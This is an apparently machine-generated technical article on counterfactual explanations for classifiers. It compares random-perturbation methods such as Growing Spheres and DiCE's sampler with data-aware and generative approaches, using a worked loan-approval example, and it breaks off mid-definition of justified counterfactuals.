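# Random Perturbation and Generative Sampling in Counterfactual Explanations

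## What counterfactual explanations are and when one counts as anomalous

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual for short, is a version of an input altered so that a classifier puts it in a different, chosen class. It shows what would have changed the decision. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, used this example to argue that people affected by automated decisions could get a useful explanation without learning anything about the model's inner workings.

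The factual instance is the original input, here the applicant on £30,000. The target class is the class that the counterfactual should reach, here "approved". In *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, Guidotti gives the standard definition: for a classifier $b$ and an instance $x$, a counterfactual is an instance $x'$ such that $b(x') \neq b(x)$ and the difference between $x$ and $x'$ is minimal. Guidotti deliberately leaves "minimal" open because its meaning depends on the application.

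Some methods search for $x'$ by changing the input at random until the decision flips, then keep the smallest change that flipped it. Others take $x'$ from a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic data. Both kinds of method can return an example that resembles no real applicant, though for different reasons.

### The loan example and Wachter's objective

As an example, a made-up lender records each applicant's income and savings in standardised units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, so people with high incomes nearly always have high savings too. The lender's classifier approves anyone whose income is at least 1, regardless of savings. It refuses an applicant at (−1, −1), who is one standard deviation below average on both.

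Wachter and his co-authors turn the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is the classifier's score for the candidate, $y'$ is the target score, and $d$ is a distance between the candidate and the factual instance. The squared term is a prediction loss, which pulls the candidate towards the target class, while the distance term pulls it back towards the applicant. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the score is close enough to $y'$.

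Suppose the lender's score is income, with $y' = 1$, and measure distance by adding up the absolute changes. Savings stays at −1, because changing it adds distance without changing the score. Income also stays at −1 while $\lambda$ is below 0.25. Above that, the best income is $1 - 1/(2\lambda)$, which gives 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.95 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.995 at $\lambda = 100$. As $\lambda$ increases, the candidate approaches the approval line and ends at (1, −1), to within the tolerance the user accepts.

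Later papers often put the weight $\lambda$ on the distance instead of the prediction loss. For example, *Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences* (2024) uses prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times distance. For any fixed weight, the trade-off is the same after rescaling, but a large $\lambda$ keeps the candidate close to the input in this version, whereas it forces the decision to flip in the original.

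The choice of distance matters more than the placing of the weight. Wachter and colleagues suggest the Manhattan distance, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a value and the median:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Because of the division, a feature that varies a lot across the population can also vary a lot in the counterfactual without counting as a big change. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged.

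### Four properties of a counterfactual

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly on four properties. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, uses the same four. Validity is whether the classifier assigns the counterfactual to the target class. Proximity is how far the counterfactual lies from the factual instance. Sparsity is how few features changed; papers often report the share that changed, so lower is better. Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data, usually the data of the target class.

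"Minimal" can refer to proximity or sparsity, and the two can favor different counterfactuals. In Guidotti's example, a customer could get a loan through a large increase in income or through several smaller changes, such as clearing other debts and owning a car. The first option is sparser because it changes only one feature, but the second may be closer to the customer's current situation.

Wachter's objective contains validity and proximity. Sparsity enters only through the choice of distance, and plausibility is absent. Furman and colleagues observe that validity and proximity alone often lead to unrealistic explanations. In the loan example, the counterfactual (1, −1) is valid, changes only one feature, and is as near as a valid counterfactual can be, but it describes a person with a high income and low savings in a population where such people hardly exist.

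### Data manifold and data density

Real data fill very little of the space that their features span. Nearly all possible grids of pixels are noise, for example, and photographs occupy a thin region called the data manifold. If income and savings had a correlation of exactly 1, every applicant would lie on the line where the two are equal, a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional plane. At a correlation of 0.9, there is no exact surface, and the applicants form a narrow ellipse with a standard deviation of about 1.38 along the line and 0.32 across it. It then makes more sense to speak of density, which is high near the line and falls quickly on either side, and "off-manifold" means lying where the density of real data is low.

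The density below which a counterfactual counts as anomalous is a matter of choice. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) use a definition from Artelt and Hammer that makes this choice explicit. They look for the nearest $x'$ that the classifier puts in the target class $y_1$ and that satisfies $q_{y_1}(x') \geq \varepsilon$, where $q_{y_1}$ is the density of real data in that class and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. A counterfactual below this threshold is anomalous. Without the density condition, they point out, the problem is the same as finding an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that fools a classifier.

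Wachter and colleagues had seen the same connection. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier assign an image to an entirely different class. Informally, this seems to happen because the altered image lies just outside the space of real images. They concluded that in the search for a close possible world, possibility is at least as important as closeness.

Nobody knows the true density of a real dataset, so methods fall back on scores of how unusual a point is. One is the Mahalanobis distance. For data with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of how much each feature varies and how features vary together), it is

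$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average in standard deviations, so the same gap counts for less in directions where the data spread out and for more where they are tightly packed. If an applicant's income $a$ and savings $b$ are measured in standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance is $(a^2 - 1.8ab + b^2)/0.19$.

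| Income, savings | Decision | Straight-line distance from the applicant | Features changed | Mahalanobis distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), the applicant | refused | 0 | 0 of 2 | 1.03 |
| (1, −1) | approved | 2 | 1 of 2 | 4.47 |
| (1, 1) | approved | 2.83 | 2 of 2 | 1.03 |

The applicant, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are all the same straight-line distance from the average. By the Mahalanobis distance, the applicant and (1, 1) are ordinary, since about 59% of the population lies further out. Only about one person in 22,000 lies at least as far out as (1, −1).

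The same formula can measure the distance between two points, with the factual instance in place of the mean. *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) uses it this way, so that changes that go against the correlations in the data count as larger. Raising only the applicant's income by 2 gives a distance of 4.59. Raising savings by 2 as well reduces the distance to 2.05, even though more has changed. For an income increase of 2, the distance is smallest, at exactly 2, when savings rise by 1.8.

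A single mean and covariance matrix describe a single ellipse, and many datasets are lumpier than that. If the data form two separate clusters, a point in the empty middle may coincide with the overall mean and score zero. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, introduced in 2000, avoids this by comparing a point only with its neighbours. It takes three steps. The reachability distance from a point $p$ to a neighbour $o$ is the ordinary distance, but never less than the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour, which smooths out chance variation at close range:

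$$\mathrm{reach}_k(p,o)=\max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\,d(p,o)\}$$

The local reachability density of $p$ is one divided by the average of these distances over the set $N_k(p)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)=\left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\mathrm{reach}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}$$

LOF is the average density of the neighbours relative to the density at the point itself:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p)=\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)}$$

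An LOF near 1 means that a point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside an even cluster must score close to 1. If the neighbours are about 0.2 from their own neighbours and the point is 0.6 from them, its LOF is about 3. To show why a local measure is needed, their paper uses an example with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just beside the tight cluster. When the stray point is closer to the tight cluster than points in the loose cluster usually are to each other, LOF can flag it without also flagging ordinary members of the loose cluster, but no single distance threshold can.

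DACE combines the two scores by minimising the squared Mahalanobis distance of the move plus a weight times the LOF of the point where it ends. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to credit approval, reports that this full objective was too demanding to compute. In practice, DACE uses a simplified distance and sets $k = 1$, so a candidate right beside one isolated record can pass as ordinary. Even with these simplifications, the number of constraints grew with the square of the number of reference records. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues found a formulation that needs only two per record.

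### Anomalous inputs, anomalous counterfactuals and uninformative ones

The word "anomalous" can describe either the factual instance, which is the applicant's own data, or the counterfactual that the method returns, and neither implies the other. The applicant at (−1, −1) is ordinary, but the nearest counterfactual, (1, −1), is anomalous. An applicant at (−1, 1), with low income and high savings, perhaps a retired person, is an anomalous input, with a Mahalanobis distance of 4.47. Yet raising that applicant's income to the approval line gives a counterfactual at (1, 1), where data points are common.

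A counterfactual can also be realistic but reveal little about the classifier. For the applicant at (−1, −1), the counterfactual (1, 1) is valid and resembles plenty of real people. A reader would naturally conclude from it that the lender wants more savings, but savings play no part in the decision. This counterfactual has low faithfulness, meaning that it reflects the pattern of the data better than what the classifier has learned. A score of unusualness can't detect this problem, because the example isn't unusual.

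Which failing matters more depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know what to do next is not helped much by a combination of income and savings that almost nobody has. Someone checking the lender's model may want the odd point (1, −1), since it isolates the one feature that affects the decision. Wachter and colleagues had something close to this second use in mind when they noted that counterfactual statements describe what the decision-maker believes, which may not match reality.

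### Two routes to a counterfactual

Random perturbation searches for counterfactuals without a model of the data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) present one such algorithm, Growing Spheres, in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*. It scatters points around the factual instance in successively wider shells, classifies each one, and keeps the nearest point whose class differs from the instance's. It needs no training data and no access to the classifier beyond its predictions. Laugel and colleagues accept that the results may be unrealistic, even absurd, since their aim is to learn about the classifier rather than the reality it approximates. They call Growing Spheres "a generative approach", but only in the sense that it generates points, without learning what real data look like.

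Generative methods start from a model that has learned to produce realistic examples. Many of them search a latent space for an example that the classifier puts in the target class. A latent space is a compressed set of coordinates from which part of the model, the decoder, builds a full data point. CounterFlow produces counterfactuals without this compressed space. It learns from pairs of similar images in different classes how to change an image from one class to another, pixel by pixel. In both approaches, plausibility comes from training. Sevellec and colleagues state that they only approximate their density condition, so the threshold $\varepsilon$ is a target that individual images are not guaranteed to meet.

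Some methods fit neither route. DACE has no generative model but accounts for the data through its cost function. It is still a minimal-change method, meaning one that seeks the smallest change that flips the decision, however it defines "small" and however it searches. Random search is only one way to find that change. Kanamori and colleagues use an integer-programming solver. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, fit a statistical model to the classifier's yes-or-no outputs and use it to choose each new query, so that they need fewer queries. They discard any candidate that LOF marks as an outlier. Wachter and colleagues use gradient search, which calculates how the classifier's score would respond to a small change in each feature and steps in the most promising direction. They restart the search from several random points because it can get stuck, but the direction it takes between restarts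 is not random.

Much of the evidence about minimal-change counterfactuals comes from gradient methods, but it also applies to random perturbation when the objective caused the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race held to its two permitted values, the search gave one student a grade-point average of −1.6 and another 8.4. When they rescaled each feature by its spread, the same two students got 3.5 and 2.9. The optimiser was the same both times, so the impossible grades came from the unscaled distance, and a random search that used that distance would tend to produce them too.

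The inference from gradient search to random perturbation is weaker when the result depends on the gradient itself. Gradient search can't work from the lender's approve-or-refuse rule alone, because the answer doesn't change until income crosses the line. It needs the score behind the decision, while random search needs only the decision. The two methods differ more in images. A gradient can combine tiny shifts in thousands of pixels, each in the direction that moves the score most, and a random draw has almost no chance of finding that combination. Random search will usually have to move further from the original image before the class flips, so the finding that gradient search ends up just outside the space of real images is poor evidence about where random perturbation would land.

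## How random perturbation finds a counterfactual

Random perturbation methods differ in where the altered values come from and in which valid counterfactual they keep. Growing Spheres keeps the nearest one it finds, while the random sampler in DiCE, a software library for counterfactual explanations, picks randomly among the valid ones.

### The Growing Spheres search

Laugel and colleagues begin with a cost. For a factual instance $x$ and a candidate $e$ that the classifier puts in the other class, it is

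$$c(x,e)=\lVert x-e\rVert_2+\gamma\,\lVert x-e\rVert_0$$

The first term is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The second adds a penalty of $\gamma$ for each feature that differs. With $\gamma=1$, raising the loan applicant's income by 2 gives a total of 3. Raising savings by 0.1 as well brings the total to about 4, almost entirely because a second feature has changed.

This cost function is hard to minimise directly because the count takes only whole-number values and the classifier is a black box. Growing Spheres therefore first looks for a nearby point, then removes unnecessary changes. Neither step uses $\gamma$, which appears only in the definition and the experimental settings.

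The search for a near point has two settings, the number of points per draw, $n$, and a starting radius, $\eta$:

1. Draw $n$ random points from the ball of radius $\eta$ around $x$ and classify them.
2. If any of them is in the other class, halve $\eta$ and draw again, until no sampled point in the ball has flipped.
3. Draw $n$ points from the shell between $\eta$ and $2\eta$. If none has flipped, move out to the shell between $2\eta$ and $3\eta$, and so on.
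4. In the first shell with a flipped point, return the flipped point closest to $x$.

The algorithm halves the radius because a large first ball may reach well past the boundary, and the nearest flipped point in a sparse sample could then be much further away than necessary. The steps above follow the published version, *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2018). The 2017 listing moves outwards before drawing points, so it skips the shell between $\eta$ and $2\eta$.

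To draw a point, the algorithm picks a direction and then a distance between the shell's inner and outer edges, each uniformly at random. The points are therefore uniform in distance rather than in volume, although Laugel and colleagues describe them as uniform over the shell. The difference is large when there are many features. In 58 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1.2% of its radius, so sampling uniformly by volume would rarely produce a point near the centre. Drawing the distance uniformly is probably the better choice, since the aim is to find nearby points.

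For the loan applicant at (−1, −1), who needs an income of at least 1, take $\eta=0.5$ and $n=100$. The first ball and the shells out to a distance of 2 contain no approved points. Several of the points sampled from the shell between 2 and 2.5 are approved, and the nearest might be (1.04, −0.7), at a distance of 2.06.

### Pruning by resetting features

A point in a random direction differs from the factual instance in every feature, so the second step of Growing Spheres undoes the changes one at a time, starting with the smallest. It resets a feature to its original value and runs the classifier again. If the decision is still flipped, it moves on to the next smallest change. It stops at the first reset that undoes the flip and returns the point as it was before that reset.

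In the candidate (1.04, −0.7), savings have changed less than income (0.3 versus 2.04), so the algorithm resets savings first. This gives (1.04, −1), which is still approved. Resetting income as well would bring back the refusal, so the algorithm returns this point. Each reset also shortens the distance to the original input, so pruning improves both sparsity and proximity.

With $D$ features there are $2^D$ combinations of resets, and the algorithm tries at most $D$ of them. It assumes that the smallest changes matter least. When the classifier is very sensitive to one feature, a tiny but essential change to that feature ends the pruning, even if larger changes to other features are unnecessary.

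Pruning also depends on an inexact search. Laugel's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, proves that if the search returned the exact nearest counterfactual, no feature could be reset. Resetting any changed feature gives a point strictly closer to $x$. If that point were still in the other class, it would be a nearer counterfactual than the nearest one, which is a contradiction.

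Suppose the lender instead approved anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 0. The nearest approved point is (0, 0), at a distance of 1.41. Resetting either feature lowers the total to −1, so the lender would refuse. The nearest counterfactual that changes only income is (1, −1), at a distance of 2. Pruning can reach it only from a candidate whose income is already at least 1, and a good search with two features would never return a candidate that far away.

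The sparsity of Growing Spheres is partly a by-product of overshooting the decision boundary. Laugel considers searching beyond the boundary on purpose, to leave more room to reset features to their original values, but rejects the idea because it would increase the distance to gain sparsity. For the same reason, the thesis drops the weighted sum of distance and sparsity and treats sparsity strictly as a second goal, after distance.

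### The news-popularity test

Laugel and colleagues tried the method on 39,644 articles from the news site Mashable, each with 58 numerical features such as the number of words in the title. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether an article would get more than 1,400 shares. The forest was right 69% of the time. For the search they set $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.001$.

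The forest predicted that an article called "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would be unpopular. Growing Spheres changed two of the article's 58 features to reverse the prediction. The least-shared Mashable article it linked to needed 2,016 more shares, and the most-shared articles with the same keywords needed 913 more on average. A journalist can read this explanation easily, but can change those numbers only by choosing different links and keywords.

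Across the 11,893 test articles, no counterfactual changed more than 20 features, and 80% changed 10 or fewer. The 2017 version reported a maximum of 17, with 80% at 9 or fewer. Neither version explains the difference, but the forest and the search both involve random draws, so some variation is expected. The changed features also differ from article to article, so 20 features would not necessarily be enough to explain the whole classifier.

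All of this sparsity comes from pruning, since the unpruned candidates differ in all 58 features. A random forest is a favourable case for pruning. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so the algorithm can undo any change that crosses no threshold without affecting the vote. In the 2017 version, Laugel and colleagues also applied the method to a support vector machine, which has a smooth boundary. The model distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s, and no counterfactual changed more than 62 of the 784 pixels.

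The papers don't report how many queries the search used, but the settings allow a rough estimate. If the features are on a common scale from 0 to 1 and the nearest flipped point is 0.1 away, the search goes through about 100 shells, or a million queries, for one explanation. Later software uses fewer queries. For example, the *Growing Sphere* implementation in the relax library defaults to 100 steps of 0.05 with 1,000 samples each.

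### The random sampler in DiCE

Growing Spheres changes all the features and then undoes as many changes as it can, whereas DiCE starts by changing one feature and changes more only if necessary. DiCE's code first draws 1,000 random values for each feature. It draws values for continuous features uniformly between the permitted minimum and maximum, and values for categorical features uniformly from the permitted categories. The ranges come from the training data unless the user sets other limits.

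The sampler then makes 1,000 copies of the factual instance. In each copy it picks one feature at random and overwrites it with one of the values drawn for that feature. It runs the classifier on all the copies and saves those in the target class. In the next round it overwrites another randomly chosen feature in each copy, keeping the first change, and tests the copies again. If it picks the same feature twice, that copy stays as it was.

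The sampler always runs at least two rounds. After that, it stops once it has saved as many different counterfactuals as the user requested, or has run as many rounds as there are features to vary. If it has saved more than requested, it returns a random selection of them.

No part of this procedure measures distance. DiCE has settings for weighting proximity and sparsity, but according to its documentation, the random method ignores both. The sampler is therefore not a minimal-change method. It limits how many features change at first, but not how much they change.

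DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* shows this effect in a worked example, using a dataset with eight features per person and a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The classifier puts one factual instance, a 27-year-old blue-collar worker with a school education, in the low-income class. The sampler generated two counterfactuals for him or her, a 39-year-old with a professional-school education and an 85-year-old with an associate degree. A run for four counterfactuals with a different random seed produced people aged 61, 67, 72 and 87, all with an associate degree. The user can prevent such large changes by listing the features that may vary or by narrowing their ranges, for example to ages between 22 and 50.

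Pruning doesn't remove these jumps either. DiCE prunes only continuous features, and only those whose change is already small. The limit for each feature is based on how far its values in the training data typically lie from their median, and by default it is at most the median absolute deviation. If a change is within the limit, the code moves the value back towards the original for as long as the counterfactual stays valid. An increase in age from 27 to 85 is far above the limit, so DiCE leaves it unchanged, whereas Growing Spheres would have tried to reset the age to 27.

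According to the documentation, random sampling gives less sparse counterfactuals than DiCE's "current" implementation, and the problem gets worse as the user requests more of them. Judging by the code, larger requests may reduce sparsity because they can force extra rounds, and each round can change one more feature. This matters only when valid copies are scarce, because two rounds of 1,000 copies are often enough for a request of four.

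The outputs printed beside the warning don't support it well. The random sampler generated four counterfactuals for each of two people, and all eight changed only one or two features. The library's genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates, changed three features in all eight of its counterfactuals. But its changes were smaller, and the only age it altered went from 27 to 26. In this example, then, the random sampler's weakness was proximity rather than sparsity. Two people are too few to test the warning, though, and it may refer to DiCE's gradient-based method or to an older version of the code.

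One row in the same documentation isn't a valid counterfactual, since the person is still in the low-income class. The row's score was probably exactly 0.5. The sampler accepts any score of 0.5 or more for the high-income class, but the function that turns scores into labels assigns a score of exactly 0.5 to the low-income class.

### What random directions cost in high dimensions

DiCE changes only a few features, so it avoids searching most of the space. Growing Spheres searches in every direction at once, so the computation it needs grows quickly as features are added.

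Let the boundary lie at a distance $r$ from the factual instance, and let $\theta$ be the angle between a random direction and the shortest path to the boundary. Travelling a distance $s$ in the random direction brings the search $s\cos\theta$ closer to the boundary, so it crosses at

$$s=\frac{r}{\cos\theta}$$

Half of all directions point away from the boundary and never cross it. For the rest, the distance to the crossing depends on $\cos\theta$. A direction is a vector of length 1, so its squared components along $D$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. If one of those axes lies along the shortest path, the component along it is $\cos\theta$. In a random direction, every squared component has the same average, so the average of $\cos^2\theta$ is $1/D$, and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size. With 100 features that is 0.1, so a typical direction that crosses the boundary does so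 at a distance of about $10r$.

The search doesn't need a typical direction, only the luckiest one. For cosines well above $1/\sqrt{D}$, the chance that a random direction beats a given value $c$ is approximately

$$P(\cos\theta>c)\approx\frac{(1-c^2)^{(D-1)/2}}{c\,\sqrt{2\pi D}}$$

For $D=100$ and $c=0.37$ this gives about 7 in 100,000. Among 10,000 directions, the expected number that do better is therefore about 0.7, which corresponds to an even chance of having at least one. The best cosine is typically about 0.37 and the nearest crossing about $r/0.37$, or $2.7r$. The exact distribution gives a median of $2.70r$. The same calculation for other numbers of features, again with 10,000 directions, gives:

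| Features | Typical cosine | Median distance to the nearest crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00r |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.11r |
| 58 (the news articles) | 0.13 | 2.10r |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.70r |
| 784 (the digit images) | 0.04 | 7.4r |

Drawing more directions improves the result very slowly. With 100 features, only about one direction in 20 million crosses the boundary within $2r$, and a search would need about $10^{39}$ attempts to find one that crosses within $1.1r$.

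Growing Spheres finds a flipped point somewhat closer than $2.7r$ because it draws new directions for every shell, so its chances of drawing one that crosses the decision boundary add up as the radius grows. With 100 features, 10,000 points per shell and shells $0.001r$ thick, the first flipped point typically appears at about $2.2r$. By then the search has covered about 2,200 shells and made about 22 million queries.

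These odds also make the halving step less reliable. An initial ball of radius $2r$ extends well past the boundary, but with 100 features a draw of 10,000 points would almost certainly contain no flipped point. The algorithm would then skip the halving and start its shells at $2r$, beyond the counterfactuals it was supposed to find.

The amount of overshoot left after pruning depends on the classifier. A candidate at $2.7r$ has moved $r$ towards the boundary and about $2.5r$ sideways. If the decision depends on a single feature, the sideways movement is spread over the other 99, at roughly $0.25r$ each. These changes are nearly always smaller than the change to the deciding feature, so pruning removes them all and the final distance is close to $r$. If the classifier gives all 100 features equal weight, the nearest counterfactual changes each by only $0.1r$, and in the random candidate these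 useful changes are obscured by sideways changes of about $0.25r$ in both directions. Pruning then often stops after a few resets, and most of the extra distance remains.

Real decision boundaries are rarely flat. If the boundary curves around the factual instance, more directions lead to it and a random perturbation is more likely to cross it, so the figures in the table are a guide rather than a prediction for any particular classifier.

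### How ACE chooses its queries

Growing Spheres makes almost no use of the answers to its earlier queries. If the lender has refused someone with an income of 0 and approved someone with an income of 1.5, the next useful query is somewhere between the two, but Growing Spheres draws at random and may well test an income of −3. Queries can be slow, and a company that owns a classifier may charge for each one. ACE, the method by Guerrero and Rojas, uses the earlier answers to choose the next query.

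It assumes that behind the yes-or-no decision there is a smooth score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, with the boundary at 0.5. The basic cost of a candidate is then

$$J(x)=d(x,\tilde{x})+\lambda\,\lvert f(x)-0.5\rvert$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the factual instance. As in the objective of Wachter and colleagues, the weight $\lambda$ grows during the search, here forcing the candidate onto the boundary. Further terms penalise large changes and discard outliers by their LOF score.

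ACE can't observe $f$, only the decision, so it estimates $f$ with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts a value for every point from the answers at nearby points, along with an uncertainty that grows with the distance from them. To choose the next query, ACE looks for the point with the highest expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;J^*-J(x)\big)\big]$$

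Here $J^*$ is the lowest cost so far. The formula averages over the values that $f$ might have at $x$ and counts any result worse than $J^*$ as zero. A point can score well because the model predicts a low cost there, or because the model is uncertain and the cost could be low. A point deep inside a region of refusals has neither advantage, so ACE doesn't query it.

After each answer, ACE refits the model, raises $\lambda$ and chooses again. Once the candidates converge, it covers the space with 8,000 evenly spread points and uses the fitted model, without further queries, to find those closest to the boundary. It then takes the one nearest to the factual instance. It repeats this process until it no longer finds a closer counterfactual.

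In a two-dimensional demonstration, ACE used 14 queries and Growing Spheres used 501. Growing Spheres found a slightly closer counterfactual, at a distance of 0.59 against 0.68 for ACE, but it changed both features while ACE changed only one. On four datasets with only numerical features, ACE averaged between 54 and 78 queries per explanation, including the 15 or 30 it starts with, while Growing Spheres averaged between about 3,000 and 139,000. Guerrero and Rojas ran these dataset tests on random forests, whose scores change in steps, so ACE worked even where its assumption of a smooth score was wrong.

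ACE reduces the number of queries but not necessarily the computing time, because it does a good deal of calculation between queries. High-dimensional data also remains a problem for it. ACE found a counterfactual for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with 59 queries, but it started its search for each new query from a compressed version of the data that captures the main ways in which the images vary. A purely random search doesn't have this information about real digits.

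### What random perturbation needs and what it leaves out

Growing Spheres needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works equally well for a neural network, a decision forest or a set of hand-written rules, as long as it can submit enough candidates. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, who knows which measurements go in but not which model the tool uses or which patients it was trained on.

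The method requires numerical features because it depends on distances, and there is no natural distance between, say, two occupations. Guerrero and Rojas applied an adapted version to tic-tac-toe boards, where each of the nine squares is a categorical feature. For one board, it found no counterfactual in 100 runs of about a million queries each.

The features also need a common scale. Laugel and colleagues assume that all features have the same range. Someone has to know those ranges, so even this method needs a little information about the data. DiCE normally takes a training dataset as input, although it can run without the full dataset. Its random sampler uses the data mainly to get the range of each feature and the limits on pruning.

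A range describes one feature at a time, and neither Growing Spheres nor DiCE's random sampler uses the correlations between features, so both can still return the unlikely applicant with a high income and low savings. Laugel and colleagues suggest that any knowledge of how the data are distributed could help the search avoid irrelevant parts of the space.

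## Why perturbed counterfactuals leave the data

Random perturbation produces unrealistic counterfactuals because most directions lead away from the data, sparse changes break the correlations between features, and classifiers make arbitrary decisions in regions where they had no training examples. The lack of a data model isn't a sufficient explanation, since a small random change to a real record could easily give another ordinary record.

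### Most directions lead away from the data

Suppose the data lie on a flat $d$-dimensional manifold in a space of $D$ features, and the factual instance lies on it too. Choose $D$ perpendicular axes so that the first $d$ run along the manifold and the others point away from it. As in the earlier calculation of the distance to the boundary, each squared component of a random direction $u$ of length 1 averages $1/D$. The average share of the squared length that runs along the manifold is therefore

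$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i^2\Big]=\frac{d}{D}$$

For a 5-dimensional manifold in a space of 100 features, an average of 5% of a random step's squared length lies along the manifold. A step of length 1 typically moves about 0.22 along the manifold and 0.97 away from it. Only about one random step in 20 has a share above 11%.

Growing Spheres keeps the nearest step that flips the decision, which can slightly increase the share of the step's squared length that lies along the manifold. In the earlier case of 100 features and 10,000 directions, the best direction had a cosine of about 0.37 with the shortest path to the boundary. In the favourable case, where that path runs along the manifold, it accounts for 14% of the squared length, and the manifold's other four dimensions add about 3%. This raises the share from 5% to 17%, but the candidate, at a distance of $2.7r$, is still about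 $2.5r$ off the manifold.

Pruning shortens the step, which brings the candidate closer to the data, but it doesn't point the step in a better direction, because changing one feature at a time is on average no better than moving at random. For each feature, some share of the squared length of a one-feature change runs along the manifold. These shares add up to $d$ over all $D$ features, however the manifold is tilted, so their average is again $d/D$. For instance, if income and savings had a correlation of 1, a change in income alone would have half its squared length along the line of real applicants and half perpendicular to it.

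Real data have some width, so how far a random step strays from them depends on its length. The loan applicants have a standard deviation of 0.32 across their ellipse. A random step of length 0.2 typically moves 0.14 across it and ends among ordinary applicants, while a step of length 2 moves 1.4, more than four standard deviations. An applicant who narrowly missed approval needs only a short step, and can therefore get a realistic counterfactual even from a method that makes no use of the data.

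### Sparse changes break correlations

For the loan applicants, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average can be split into two parts, with income $a$ and savings $b$:

$$d_M^2=a^2+\frac{(b-0.9a)^2}{0.19}$$

The first part measures how unusual the income is, and the second how unusual the savings are for someone with that income. At (1, −1), the counterfactual that changes income alone, the parts are 1 and 19, for a total of 20. Neither value is unusual by itself, but people with an income of 1 have savings of 0.9 on average, so nearly all the distance comes from the combination.

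The realistic counterfactual (1, 0.9) scores only 1, but it changes both features and lies 2.76 from the applicant instead of 2. A minimal-change method will therefore rank (1, −1) above it, whether the method counts changed features or measures straight-line distance. A better search wouldn't change this, because (1, −1) is the correct answer to the problem as posed.

In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) give examples of features linked more strictly than by correlation. Raising the pressure on a liquid raises its boiling point, so a counterfactual can't change one without changing the other.

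The effect also appears in methods that use no randomness. *P2CE* (Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) tested an earlier algorithm, MAPOCAM, which searches a grid of permitted values for the smallest changes that flip the decision. The grid lists each feature's values separately, so it includes combinations of values that never occur together. On Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting income, an outlier detector flagged 58% of MAPOCAM's counterfactuals for a neural network and 14% of those for a set of decision trees. For one person, MAPOCAM suggested two counterfactuals that combined a capital gain of several thousand dollars with a capital loss of several hundred, and the detector flagged both.

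Two real records rarely differ in only one or two features. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) compared records from different classes in 20 standard datasets. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in at most two features, and the highest figure was 1.5%, for data on blood alcohol. Such pairs are rare partly because the comparison required exact matches, and two abalones hardly ever have the same weight to the last decimal. When Keane and Smyth treated nearly equal values as the same, just over 20% of the abalones had at least one partner in another class that differed in at most two features. For a dataset on liver disorders, the figure was still only 4%.

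### Arbitrary decisions far from the training data

A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. Some of these assignments are accidents of how the model fits its data. A random forest may label a small rectangle "approved" in the middle of a refused region, although no approved applicant was there. This hardly affects the model's accuracy, because real applicants seldom fall in the rectangle, but a search for the nearest change of class can easily end there.

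Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a way to recognise such cases. They call a counterfactual $e$ justified if a continuous path $h$ connects it to a training instance $a$ that the classifier correctly puts in the same class, without leaving that class on the way:

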